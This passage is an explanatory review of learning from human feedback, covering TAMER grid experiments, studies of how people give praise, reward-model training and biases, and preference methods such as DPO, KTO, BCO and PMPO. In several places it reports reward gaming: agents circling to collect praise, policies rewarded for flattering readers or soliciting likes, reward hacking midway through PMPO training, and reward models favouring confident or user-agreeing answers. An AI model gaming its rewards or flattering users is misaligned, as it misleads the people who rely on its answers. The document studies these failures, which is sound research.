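When Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with a continuing task, 14 of 20 agents with γ = 0.9 reached the water five times, as did 19 of 23 with γ = 0.99 and 12 of 23 with γ = 1. The far-sighted agents had also learned something about the task's goal. The researchers then blocked the best route near its end for the successful agents. With γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way to the water, compared with 1 of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with γ = 0.7 or 0. The short-sighted agents had learned which way to turn on each square, and this didn't help much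 after the route changed.

The remedy works less well when the agent can't plan over every possible state. A program can recalculate the value of every square on a 30-square grid many times between moves, but in a larger task it has to concentrate on states near its current position. Knox and Stone tested a planner that does this, with γ = 0.99. In the continuing task, the median agent took 250 moves to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the full planner. They suspect that praise makes familiar squares look valuable while distant ones keep their initial value of zero, so the agent stays where it has already been praised. While it stays there, the trainer can't react to moves near the goal.

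Another experiment added a pit that the robot had to avoid. When the task ended at either the pit or the water, the limited planner did better than the full planner, probably because it was worse at finding the loops that gave positive reward. A less capable optimiser can therefore produce better behaviour when the reward is wrong.

Giving only punishment would also remove every loop that earns net positive reward, but the agent would prefer any quick ending, including falling into the pit. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for practical use and far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a direction for research. Researchers now also study short-sighted learning as a safeguard for more capable systems.

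### Do trainers mean their rewards to be added up?

Trainers might create loops by accident while trying to set up good incentives, or they might not intend their feedback as an incentive at all. A dog owner who says "good dog" at each correct step may mean only that the step was correct, and expect the dog to understand it that way. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment designed to distinguish these explanations, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extends it.

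Participants had to teach virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house, on a grid of nine squares. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. They used a slider that ran from an electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to +1. A teacher who expected the dogs to maximise their total reward would have to avoid rewarding them for going in circles.

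Almost all participants gave the dog a net reward for walking in a loop. One six-step loop took the dog along most of the path, back through the garden and round to the start, and earned an average total of +1.20. To check that this result didn't depend on how feedback was converted to numbers, Ho and colleagues also asked participants what a dog would prefer, such as whether it would choose two scoldings followed by three praises over nothing at all. Based on these answers, 36 of the 39 participants had rewarded at least one loop that they believed a dog would find worthwhile.

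Whether the feedback was physical or spoken made little difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half used only spoken praise and scolding. Thirty-six of 40 in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the spoken group rewarded at least one loop. People seem to have used even physical rewards, such as biscuits, to comment on what the agent did.

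Of the 39 people in the first experiment, 15 roughly followed the pattern of commenting on whether the move was correct, but another 16 praised any move onto the path, even in the wrong direction. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Neither theory had predicted this, and it creates even simpler loops, since a dog can earn praise by walking back and forth.

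People might still correct their incentives while watching one dog learn. In another experiment, 37 participants trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of feedback. After two in-game days of perfect performance, the dog walked the six-step loop and still earned +0.67 on average. When a different group of 41 saw seven perfect days, the loop's average total was lower, at 0.19, and not distinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps had fallen but not disappeared. COACH would predict this gradual decline, but it is also consistent with the view that people eventually withdraw incentives they no longer need.

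The most direct test used dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Each of 180 participants trained one dog for ten in-game days. Some dogs maximised their total reward, while others treated each reward or punishment as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house. The others learned to collect praise on the path. Participants didn't give these dogs less praise for intermediate steps, although they could watch this exploitation happen.

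The task itself wasn't too hard for reward-maximising dogs, which learned it in simulations from a teacher who gave a large reward at the house, moderate punishments for walking backward or entering the garden, and no praise along the way. The results were similar with 180 people whose dogs never explored at random, and with 180 who trained simulated preschool children.

Knox and Stone's participants adapted more than these participants did, so people may be able to learn to set incentives if an agent responds badly enough. The experiments also used small grids and short sessions, and teachers lost nothing by giving praise. They provide only indirect evidence of what people intended, by showing which kind of learner their feedback suits. The evidence still favours the view that people use feedback to communicate, because participants kept giving the same kind of feedback even when it visibly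 failed to teach a reward-maximising learner.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that interpreting feedback as communication also explains why feedback can keep affecting behaviour after it stops. A student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences may go on writing them after graduation, when the mentor no longer reads the work. If praise were only a reward to maximise, the student would have no reason to continue once it stopped. The paper draws on existing research rather than a new experiment.

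In the two-step example, the trainer sincerely and correctly judges each step toward the goal as right and each step back as wrong, whichever lap the agent is on. The exploitable error arises only when the agent treats these judgements as rewards and adds them up. A more careful trainer, or many such trainers, would give the same feedback and produce the same loop.

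## Reward models: predicting judgements that nobody gave

A trainer at a keyboard can react to a robot's every move, but nobody can read every answer a chatbot writes during training. Each update to the policy needs rewards for new answers, most of which nobody has read, so a reward model supplies the rewards by predicting how people would judge them.

TAMER did this for one trainer and a simple task. Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to simulated robots and video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers then trained a neural network to assign a reward to each moment, so that the total for each clip predicted people's choices. For an agent that adds up its rewards, comparisons of whole clips are more suitable than praise for single steps. People judged less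 than 1% of what the agents did. Chatbot developers later adopted the method, usually with one reward for the whole answer, so the policy has no separately rewarded steps to repeat.

### From text to a score

A reward model for a chatbot usually starts as a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and keep the vector f(x, y) that the model computes from the question x and the answer y. The reward is the dot product of this vector with a vector of weights, w:

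r(x, y) = w · f(x, y)

Rocchio's search engine scored documents in the same way, with the query in place of w. Similar answers have similar vectors, so a single judgement changes the scores of many answers that nobody has judged. A thumbs up for the correct baking answer might raise the scores of answers that give quantities, mention lemon juice, or use the same friendly tone. Which of these rises most depends on what the language model learned earlier and on the other judgements in the data.

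### The loss for paired preferences

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum with one term for each pair. Changing the sign gives a loss to minimise. For a pair in which a person chose y₊ over y₋, the loss is

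−log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ).

It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. A gradient step on this loss changes the weights by

α · (1 − p) · ( f(x, y₊) − f(x, y₋) ),

where α is again the step size and p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. This is Rocchio's update with equal weight on the liked and the disliked item, except that the step shrinks as the prediction improves. Training normally adjusts the rest of the network as well, so the vectors also change.

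Comparisons don't fix the level of the rewards, which can differ from prompt to prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A developer could add 5 to the score of every answer about baking and subtract 5 from every answer about tax without changing any prediction. A score of −14.5 therefore means nothing by itself, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF*. This does no harm when training only involves choosing between answers to the same question, because the added amount cancels out. But the developer can't use the scores to find the subjects on which its chatbot gives bad advice, or to withhold every answer below a fixed score.

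The size of a difference in reward reflects how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. Suppose 95% of readers prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. The difference in reward is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. Suppose also that only one reader in ten can tell that a cake recipe has the wrong amount of baking soda, and the others choose at random. The correct recipe wins 55% of the time, a difference of 0.2. The difference for the spelling mistake is almost fifteen times as large, even though the baking soda error ruins the cake. Optimisation depends on these sizes as well as on the order of the answers, and Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

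### The loss for binary labels

With binary labels, the model assigns each output a score s and predicts approval with probability σ(s). Let z be 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. The same reasoning, which makes the recorded labels as probable as possible, gives the cross-entropy loss:

−z · log σ(s) − (1 − z) · log(1 − σ(s))

A gradient step changes the weights by α · (z − σ(s)) · f(x, y), which raises the score after an approval and lowers it after a disapproval. If people approve a kind of answer 30% of the time, these changes balance when σ(s) is 0.3, so the model learns the approval rate. Predictions of 0.3 for tax answers and 0.8 for baking answers would show the company that its chatbot does worse on tax, provided every user gave a label.

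Most users give no feedback. A company that trains on its own logs can treat every output without a like as a dislike, or use only the outputs that somebody rated. Either way, the measured level of approval depends partly on how readily people react.

#### Rare likes

Suppose users like 0.1% of outputs. A million outputs then include 1,000 liked ones, and most training batches contain hardly any. To save compute, a developer might keep all the liked outputs but only a random 9,000 of the 999,000 others, so that liked outputs make up 10% of the data. Keeping one in 111 of the other outputs multiplies the odds of a like by 111 for every kind of output.

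The predictions have to be converted back before anyone reads them as real rates. A predicted 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In general,

true odds = predicted odds × (0.001/0.999) / (0.1/0.9),

which here gives 0.25 / 111 = 0.00225, or a probability of about 0.22%. A product manager who took the 20% literally would overestimate the like rate almost ninetyfold.

The correction lowers the log-odds by the same 4.7 for every output, so it doesn't change their order. It also doesn't affect training if the reward is the score s, which is itself the log-odds. But if the reward is the predicted probability, two answers with predictions of 20% and 50% differ in reward by 30 percentage points before the correction and by 0.67 points after it. With the same β, using the uncorrected predictions therefore puts about 45 times as much optimisation pressure on the model being trained.

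#### Silence counted as disapproval

A model that predicts likes, such as the one Meta built for its "Love" reaction, learns from the product of two quantities. If dissatisfied users never press like,

P(like) = P(satisfied) × P(reacts, given satisfied).

Suppose a plain, correct baking answer satisfies 90% of readers, and 0.5% of the satisfied ones press like. A chattier answer with a joke satisfies only 60%, but 2% of those press like. The plain answer has a like rate of 0.45% and the chatty one 1.2%. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and the reward is the score s, the best policy with β = 1 gives the chatty answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it almost always gives the chatty answer.

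The second factor also has much more room to rise. If an answer already satisfies 83% of readers, satisfying the rest would multiply its likes by only about 1.2. But if 0.5% of satisfied readers press like, persuading the rest to do so would multiply its likes by 200. An answer could raise that share by flattering readers, or simply by asking for a like.

A company can avoid treating silence as disapproval by training only on outputs that users rated. Among those,

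odds of thumbs up = odds of satisfaction × (reaction rate of satisfied users / reaction rate of dissatisfied users).

If dissatisfied users are always ten times as likely to react as satisfied ones, every score falls by the same amount and the ranking of answers stays the same. The ranking can change if an answer's style affects that ratio. For example, a warm apology might make a disappointed reader reluctant to press thumbs down without making the answer more useful.

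#### Scoring the topic instead of the answer

People also react more on some topics than on others. Suppose a chatbot gives equal numbers of answers about recipes and tax, and users like 2% of the recipe answers and 0.2% of the tax answers. A model that recognised only the topic, and gave every recipe answer the same high score and every tax answer the same low one, would rank a random liked answer above a random unliked one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Its scores would not teach the policy to prefer one recipe answer over another, though the developers might think it was a decent reward model.

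Worse, a reward model that can detect the topic from the answer may reward the policy for changing the subject. A reply about tax deductions could score higher by mentioning cake. Paired preferences largely avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt. With binary labels, a developer can test the reward model on several answers to one question, or subtract the average score for each question before training the policy.

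People can differ in what they approve of as well as in how often they approve. Wang and colleagues observe that the most upvoted comment is the funniest one on some Reddit forums, but usually the most correct one on a mathematics forum. A single approval score mixes how funny a comment is with how correct it is.

### Asking for reasons

Wang and colleagues' RLBFF method ties every binary judgement to a stated principle, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The researchers started with paragraphs in which paid annotators had explained what they thought of chatbot answers. The researchers had a language model extract the principles and cite the passage that supported each one. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample,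 their majority view matched the extracted judgement in 88.9% of cases.

The resulting reward model outputs yes or no for whether an answer satisfies a given principle, and its score is the log-odds of yes. The researchers compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on paired preferences over the same prompts and answers. Each test item has a better and a worse answer, and the figures show how often the reward model ranked the better one higher.

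| Training labels | Principle used in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired preferences | None | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| One binary label, helpful or not | Helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Binary labels with many principles | Accuracy of information throughout | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Binary labels with many principles | Chosen for each category of question | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Most of the gain on JudgeBench disappears when the same principle is used throughout. Choosing a principle for each category gives the model information that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't get, and some of the choices were unnatural, such as "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions. The gain on RM-Bench is more robust. On its hard items, which pair a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one, the model with principles scored 80.5% and the Bradley–Terry model 64.2%. On the easy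 items, where style favours the correct answer, the Bradley–Terry model did better, 89.2% to 85.5%. This suggests that stated principles made the reward model less dependent on style.

The table also shows that binary labels can match paired preferences when annotators label everything they read. These labels were only slightly unbalanced, with 64.6% yes. Balancing them meant discarding a little over half the data, and it lowered the RM-Bench score to 81.5% without changing the other score. These results are weak evidence about product logs in which 0.1% of outputs have a like.

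Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Developers often train them by rewarding the right choice, but a model can guess right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues found that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the answer that people preferred, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 44% for one smaller model that specialised in such judgements. A language model assessed each critique by comparing it with one a person had written, so a sound point that the person hadn't raised could count as a flaw.

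The researchers gave a reward model extra reward when it made the right choice and its main criticisms matched the human ones. Because few datasets contain human critiques, they also trained a second model to predict this match for data without them, and kept updating it as the reward model's critiques changed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average score over seven test sets rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores. The critiques also became more specific, using "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

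In a further test, they trained one policy with this reward model and another with a reward model that had learned only from right choices. The first policy won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. Four language models judged the answers, and the first policy's lead ranged from about 5 points with two of them to 23 with another. Its answers were shorter, so a bias toward longer answers can't explain the result.

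Separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity are a less resource-intensive source of detail, but they are scarce, and models trained on them alone often perform poorly. Zhang and colleagues put two sets of weights on one shared network. One learns from paired preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learns to predict the separate ratings. With 40,000 pairs and a small base model, the preference score reached 71.0% on the RewardBench test, compared with 64.2% for a model trained on pairs alone. With 400,000 pairs and a different, larger set of ratings, the gain was smaller, from 68.2% to 72.8%.

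The combination helped the ratings more. With a larger base model, adding 40,000 pairs raised the score for the average of the predicted ratings from 66.0% to 79.9%. The paper claims that a 7-billion-parameter version outperforms a model ten times its size, which is true by 0.2 points (89.0% to 88.8%).

### What current reward models get wrong

A reward model can use any feature that separates approved answers from disapproved ones, including features that people don't care about. If the better answers in the data are also longer, the comparisons can't show whether people chose them for their length or their content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other surface features that may affect scores, including exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs.

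In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models: three from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on a network called DeBERTa. To isolate the effect of length, they paired an incorrect answer to a school mathematics question with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one more than twice as long. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models instead gave higher scores to short wrong answers than to long correct ones. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

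All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Even when both versions of an answer were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher. A policy trained on such scores is rewarded for sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

To test for agreement with the user, the researchers kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added the user's suggestion to the question. They also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and measured how closely the level with the highest reward tracked the model's accuracy.

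| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right | Correlation of favoured confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 0.00 |
| Skywork, 0.6 billion parameters | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.07 |
| Skywork, 8 billion, based on Qwen | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.18 |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| Skywork, 8 billion, based on Llama | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.35 |

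In almost a quarter of cases, even the best model abandoned an answer it had scored correctly because the user suggested something else. The Allen Institute's model nearly always sided with users who were right, but it also sided with most who were wrong. Agreement is hard to separate from accuracy because users are often right. The DeBERTa model had a different weakness, which was that even a correct suggestion from the user made it drop the correct answer about 40% of the time.

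Reward models can also have a subtler bias for or against the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing compared with that of others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. Preference datasets contain many answers from a few families of models, so a reward model may learn to favour their style.

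These measurements come mostly from questions with known answers, where a wrong score is easy to identify, so they may poorly estimate the size of the same biases in open conversation. Even a small bias matters because optimisation can enlarge it.

### Biases that raters share

Some errors may enter the data before any reward model learns from it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions could change what paid raters prefer. Raters who spend weeks reading about violence or self-harm, under time pressure and with little support, might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation.

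Suppose that 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and that the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer from 50% to 65%. The comforting answer then wins 53% of all comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it an advantage of 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't shrink this advantage. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3.

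Companies often check quality by looking for raters who disagree with their colleagues, but this misses a shift that the colleagues share. The filter in RLBFF has the same limitation, since it keeps exactly the judgements all annotators agree on. Shared conditions may also make raters' errors correlated, so that each extra rater adds less information. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure, but the shift would exist even if the raters were independent.

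Nobody has tested the proposal. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who may work under different conditions from people who compare chatbot answers. The proposal predicts that a rater's preference for answers that validate the user will grow with exposure to distressing material, but testing this requires the companies' records of individual raters. Outsiders can check whether a chatbot is unusually comforting on prompts about distress but not on neutral ones, although a company might have trained it to respond that way on purpose.

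## Training directly on approved and disapproved answers

Training with a reward model is cumbersome because the policy has to keep generating new answers for the reward model to score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the reward model and trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons with an ordinary classification loss. Later methods also skip the reward model, but train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers.

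### The policy as its own reward model

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to question x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Every policy therefore implies a reward. If training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model, the policy behaves as though that answer had a high reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function that a Bradley–Terry model could learn, up to an amount that depends only on the question.

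Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question, so Z(x) cancels. Let h(y) be the log-ratio, log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), for the policy in training. For a pair in which a person chose y₊ over y₋, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · h(y₊) − β · h(y₋) ).

A gradient step changes the policy's parameters by

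α · β · (1 − p) · ( ∇ log π(y₊|x) − ∇ log π(y₋|x) ),

where α is again the step size and p is now the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the person's choice. The chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one and, as in reward-model training, the step shrinks as p rises. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor (1 − p), the model could degenerate.

The loss determines where training stops less firmly than the derivation suggests. If 95% of people prefer y₊, the loss is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by 2.9/β, so a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. But most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so the recorded preference is unanimous. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, whatever β is, and the developer has to stop training early. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can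 also fall while both answers become less likely.

A thumbs up rates a single answer, with no second answer to compare it to, so Z(x) doesn't cancel. Methods for binary labels compare the answer to a baseline instead.

### KTO: a running baseline and a saturating loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their baseline from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, become less sensitive to differences further from that point, and feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Its loss is

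- for an approved answer, λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β · (h(y) − z₀) ) ]
- for a disapproved answer, λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β · (z₀ − h(y)) ) ]

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much approvals and disapprovals count, and z₀ is the baseline. The update makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Because σ flattens in both directions, the update is strongest for answers near the baseline and weaker for those far above or below it.

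In theory, the baseline z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If training just made many answers more likely, z₀ would rise too and cancel the gain, so the policy has to learn what sets the approved answers apart. Calculating the divergence exactly would require generating new answers. KTO instead pairs each question in a batch with the answer to another question, such as a baking question with an answer about tax. It then sets z₀ to the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or to zero if the average is negative.

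The two weights let a developer correct for unequal numbers of approvals and disapprovals. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving approvals 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of disapprovals. With ten disapprovals for every approval, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. This slightly favours gains over losses, the reverse of what prospect theory describes. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving disapprovals more weight. They also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge monetary gambles, so the case for KTO rests more on how well it works than on its psychology.

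### BCO: a classifier with a shifted reward

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, reached a similar method, BCO, from the cross-entropy loss for binary labels. They use the implied reward β · h(y) as the classifier's score and subtract a shift δ:

- for an approved answer, −log σ( β · h(y) − δ )
- for a disapproved answer, −log σ( δ − β · h(y) )

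This also raises the probability of approved answers and lowers that of disapproved ones. For any approved and disapproved answer to the same question, the sum of their losses is greater than the DPO loss, because (1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b)) is greater than 1 + e^(−a−b) for any a and b. Lowering the sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

The ceiling is tightest when δ lies halfway between the two implied rewards. When labels are unpaired, BCO averages the implied rewards of all approved answers, does the same for all disapproved answers, and sets δ halfway between the two averages.

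Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's baseline, z₀, obstructs training because it can't go below zero. The log-ratio, averaged over answers from the reference model, starts at zero and becomes negative once the policy has moved. Suppose, with β = 1, that approved answers now average a log-ratio of −1 and disapproved ones −3. BCO sets δ to −2 and pushes typical answers of both kinds with a strength of 0.27. KTO, with z₀ at zero, pushes the approved answer with a strength of 0.20 and the disapproved one with only 0.05. KTO's main effect is therefore to raise the approved answer's probability back toward its level under the reference model.

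### One approved and one disapproved answer

Suppose a reader approves the correct baking answer and disapproves the wrong one. The table shows how strongly each method then raises the log probability of the correct answer and lowers the log probability of the wrong one, before multiplying by the step size. For simplicity, β, λ_D and λ_U are 1, and both baselines are zero.

| Probability compared with the reference model | DPO, each answer | KTO, correct answer | KTO, wrong answer | BCO, correct answer | BCO, wrong answer |
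|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unchanged | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct answer doubled, wrong answer halved | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correct answer a twentieth, wrong answer five times | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the DPO loss for the pair is −log 0.8, or 0.22, and the KTO loss for each answer is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The correct answer's probability has doubled, so its log-ratio is 0.69. If KTO's baseline rose to 0.69 as well, that log-ratio would no longer exceed the baseline. The correct answer's push would rise to 0.25, and the wrong answer's would fall to 0.16.

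The methods differ most in the last row, where the policy has learned the opposite of what the reader wanted. DPO and BCO make their largest updates there, while KTO makes almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because when the policy has made an approved answer very unlikely, the approval may have been a misclick. However, KTO can also fail to learn from a correct label that is hard to learn, and they suggest a lower β and more passes over the data to reduce this risk.

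### Disagreement and unpopular topics

The same answer may get both thumbs up and thumbs down. KTO's saturating function has the same slope on both sides of the baseline, so the two labels push the answer's probability in opposite directions with equal strength, apart from their weights. If the weights are equal, KTO keeps pushing in the direction of the more common label until the function flattens out. BCO stops when the classifier's prediction matches the answer's approval rate.

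When people disagree about which answer is better, DPO also changes the reference model's odds by only a limited amount. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model gives B 100 times as often. With β = 0.1, the best DPO policy multiplies the odds of A by about 58, so it still gives B more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as a worst case that KTO avoids, but they acknowledge that following the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

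Like a reward model trained on binary labels, KTO can end up favoring answers for their topic instead of their quality. For example, a log might have ten disapprovals for every approval, with KTO weights of λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1. The net push on an answer's probability then has the same sign as 10q − (1 − q), where q is the share of the time people approve the answer. KTO therefore makes the answer more likely when q is above 1/11, the approval rate of the whole log. If people approve 5% of tax answers and 15% of recipes, KTO makes typical tax answers less likely and typical recipes more likely.

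An early version of BCO corrected for this by training a small classifier to predict from the question alone whether the answer would get a thumbs up, then giving disapprovals less weight on questions where approval was unlikely. In the tax example, this makes the net push depend on whether an answer does better than other tax answers. Jung and colleagues tested the correction on ratings of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose answers got top scores much less often on factual questions than in open conversation. A model with 1.6 billion parameters beat GPT-3.5's answers in 12.2% of comparisons after training with the plain classifier loss, 13.8% with the shift alone, 14.8% with the reweighting alone and 16.2% with both. The 2025 version of the paper builds BCO from only the classifier loss and the shift.

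### Separate terms for approval and disapproval

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, proposed a method that works even if people give only one kind of label. It is called PMPO, after an earlier algorithm, MPO, and it maximises

w · E₊[ log π(y|x) ] − (1 − w) · E₋[ log π(y|x) ] − β · KL( π_ref ‖ π ).

E₊ is the average over approved answers and E₋ the average over disapproved answers. The weight w, from 0 to 1, sets the balance between them. Training with this formula raises the likelihood of approved answers, lowers that of disapproved ones, and penalises distance from the reference model. Unlike the usual penalty, this KL divergence averages over the reference model's answers rather than the policy's, so it becomes large when the policy almost stops giving an answer that the reference model often gives.

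With approvals alone (w = 1), the method is ordinary imitation of approved answers and needs no penalty. With disapprovals alone (w = 0), the result depends on β. Suppose the reference model gives the two baking answers equally often and readers disapprove of only the wrong one. With β = 4, the best policy gives the wrong answer a third of the time, and with β = 2 it never does. Below 2, there is no best policy, because the objective rises without limit as the probability of the wrong answer approaches zero. In a neural network, pushing one answer's probability ever closer to zero can destabilise the whole model, since the same parameters produce every other answer.

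The β needed to remove exactly the disapproved answers is 1 divided by their share of the reference model's output. If readers disapproved of a tenth of the answers, β would need to be 10. PMPO uses one value of β for all inputs, so a value that suits one question may be too weak for another.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated control tasks, with labels from a learned model instead of people. On tasks such as making a humanoid figure walk, PMPO learned from rejected actions alone when β was above 1. For a robot stacking task, the researchers had 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, and labelled the steps in the first 40,000. Imitating all the attempts earned an average reward of 24, and learning from the accepted steps alone earned 27. Combining imitation with the rejected steps earned 77, and adding the accepted steps raised that to 93. The researchers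 chose the data to make the effect strong, and they say it might be weaker in more natural settings.

They also trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 500,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences labeled two as approved and two as disapproved. Using both labels raised the reward faster than using either alone, and the results were competitive with DPO. But midway through training, the version with both labels began to do worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4, which the researchers describe as reward hacking. Training directly on readers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would avoid the errors that a separate reward model adds, but the labels would still reflect readers' fondness for crisp answers.

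### KTO and DPO in practice

In 2024, the evidence seemed to favour KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained two families of models, one with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and the other with 7 to 30 billion. For KTO, they split each preference pair into one approved and one disapproved answer. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those in the original data. When both methods followed ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that fine-tuning, KTO was significantly better than DPO at 7 and 30 billion parameters in the larger family, where DPO models tended to ramble. There was no significant difference in the other family.

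On a test of school mathematics, a model scored 39.0% before training with either method, 40.0% after training with DPO, and 53.5% after training with KTO instead. On a test of general knowledge, the DPO and KTO scores differed by only 0.4 points.

To test uneven labels, the researchers discarded 90% of the approved answers, leaving ten disapproved answers for each approved one. After reweighting, a KTO model with 7 billion parameters still outperformed DPO. But the paper also reports that DPO and similar methods gave practically no gain over fine-tuning at that size, so DPO was a weak baseline. The labels were also much less uneven than in a log where 0.1% of outputs have a like, and somebody had rejected the disapproved answers, not just ignored them.

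In another test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the OpenAssistant dataset using only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO won 63.1% of comparisons, against 65.2% with all the answers and 60.0% for DPO. KTO evidently worked without pairs, but its lead over DPO is uncertain because the 90% confidence intervals extend almost 4 points either way.

Jung and colleagues got a less favourable result for KTO in the 2025 version of their paper, which used newer Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two datasets of preference pairs, KTO generally did worse than DPO, while BCO roughly matched it. They also used a dataset of answers that people had rated for helpfulness, and counted a score of 4 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. On this dataset, BCO outperformed DPO with all four models, but KTO did so only with the two smaller ones.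 Part of BCO's advantage may come from the labels, because when both answers to a question scored below 4, BCO trained the model to treat both as inadequate, whereas DPO still trained it to prefer one of them.

The two papers also report conflicting results on the shape of the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that replacing KTO's saturating function with a logarithmic one, as in BCO, lowered the mathematics score by 11 points. Jung and colleagues obtained their better results with a logarithmic loss and a different baseline. The learning rate may explain some of the conflict. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times that of DPO, but Jung and colleagues kept every setting except the number of passes the same across methods.

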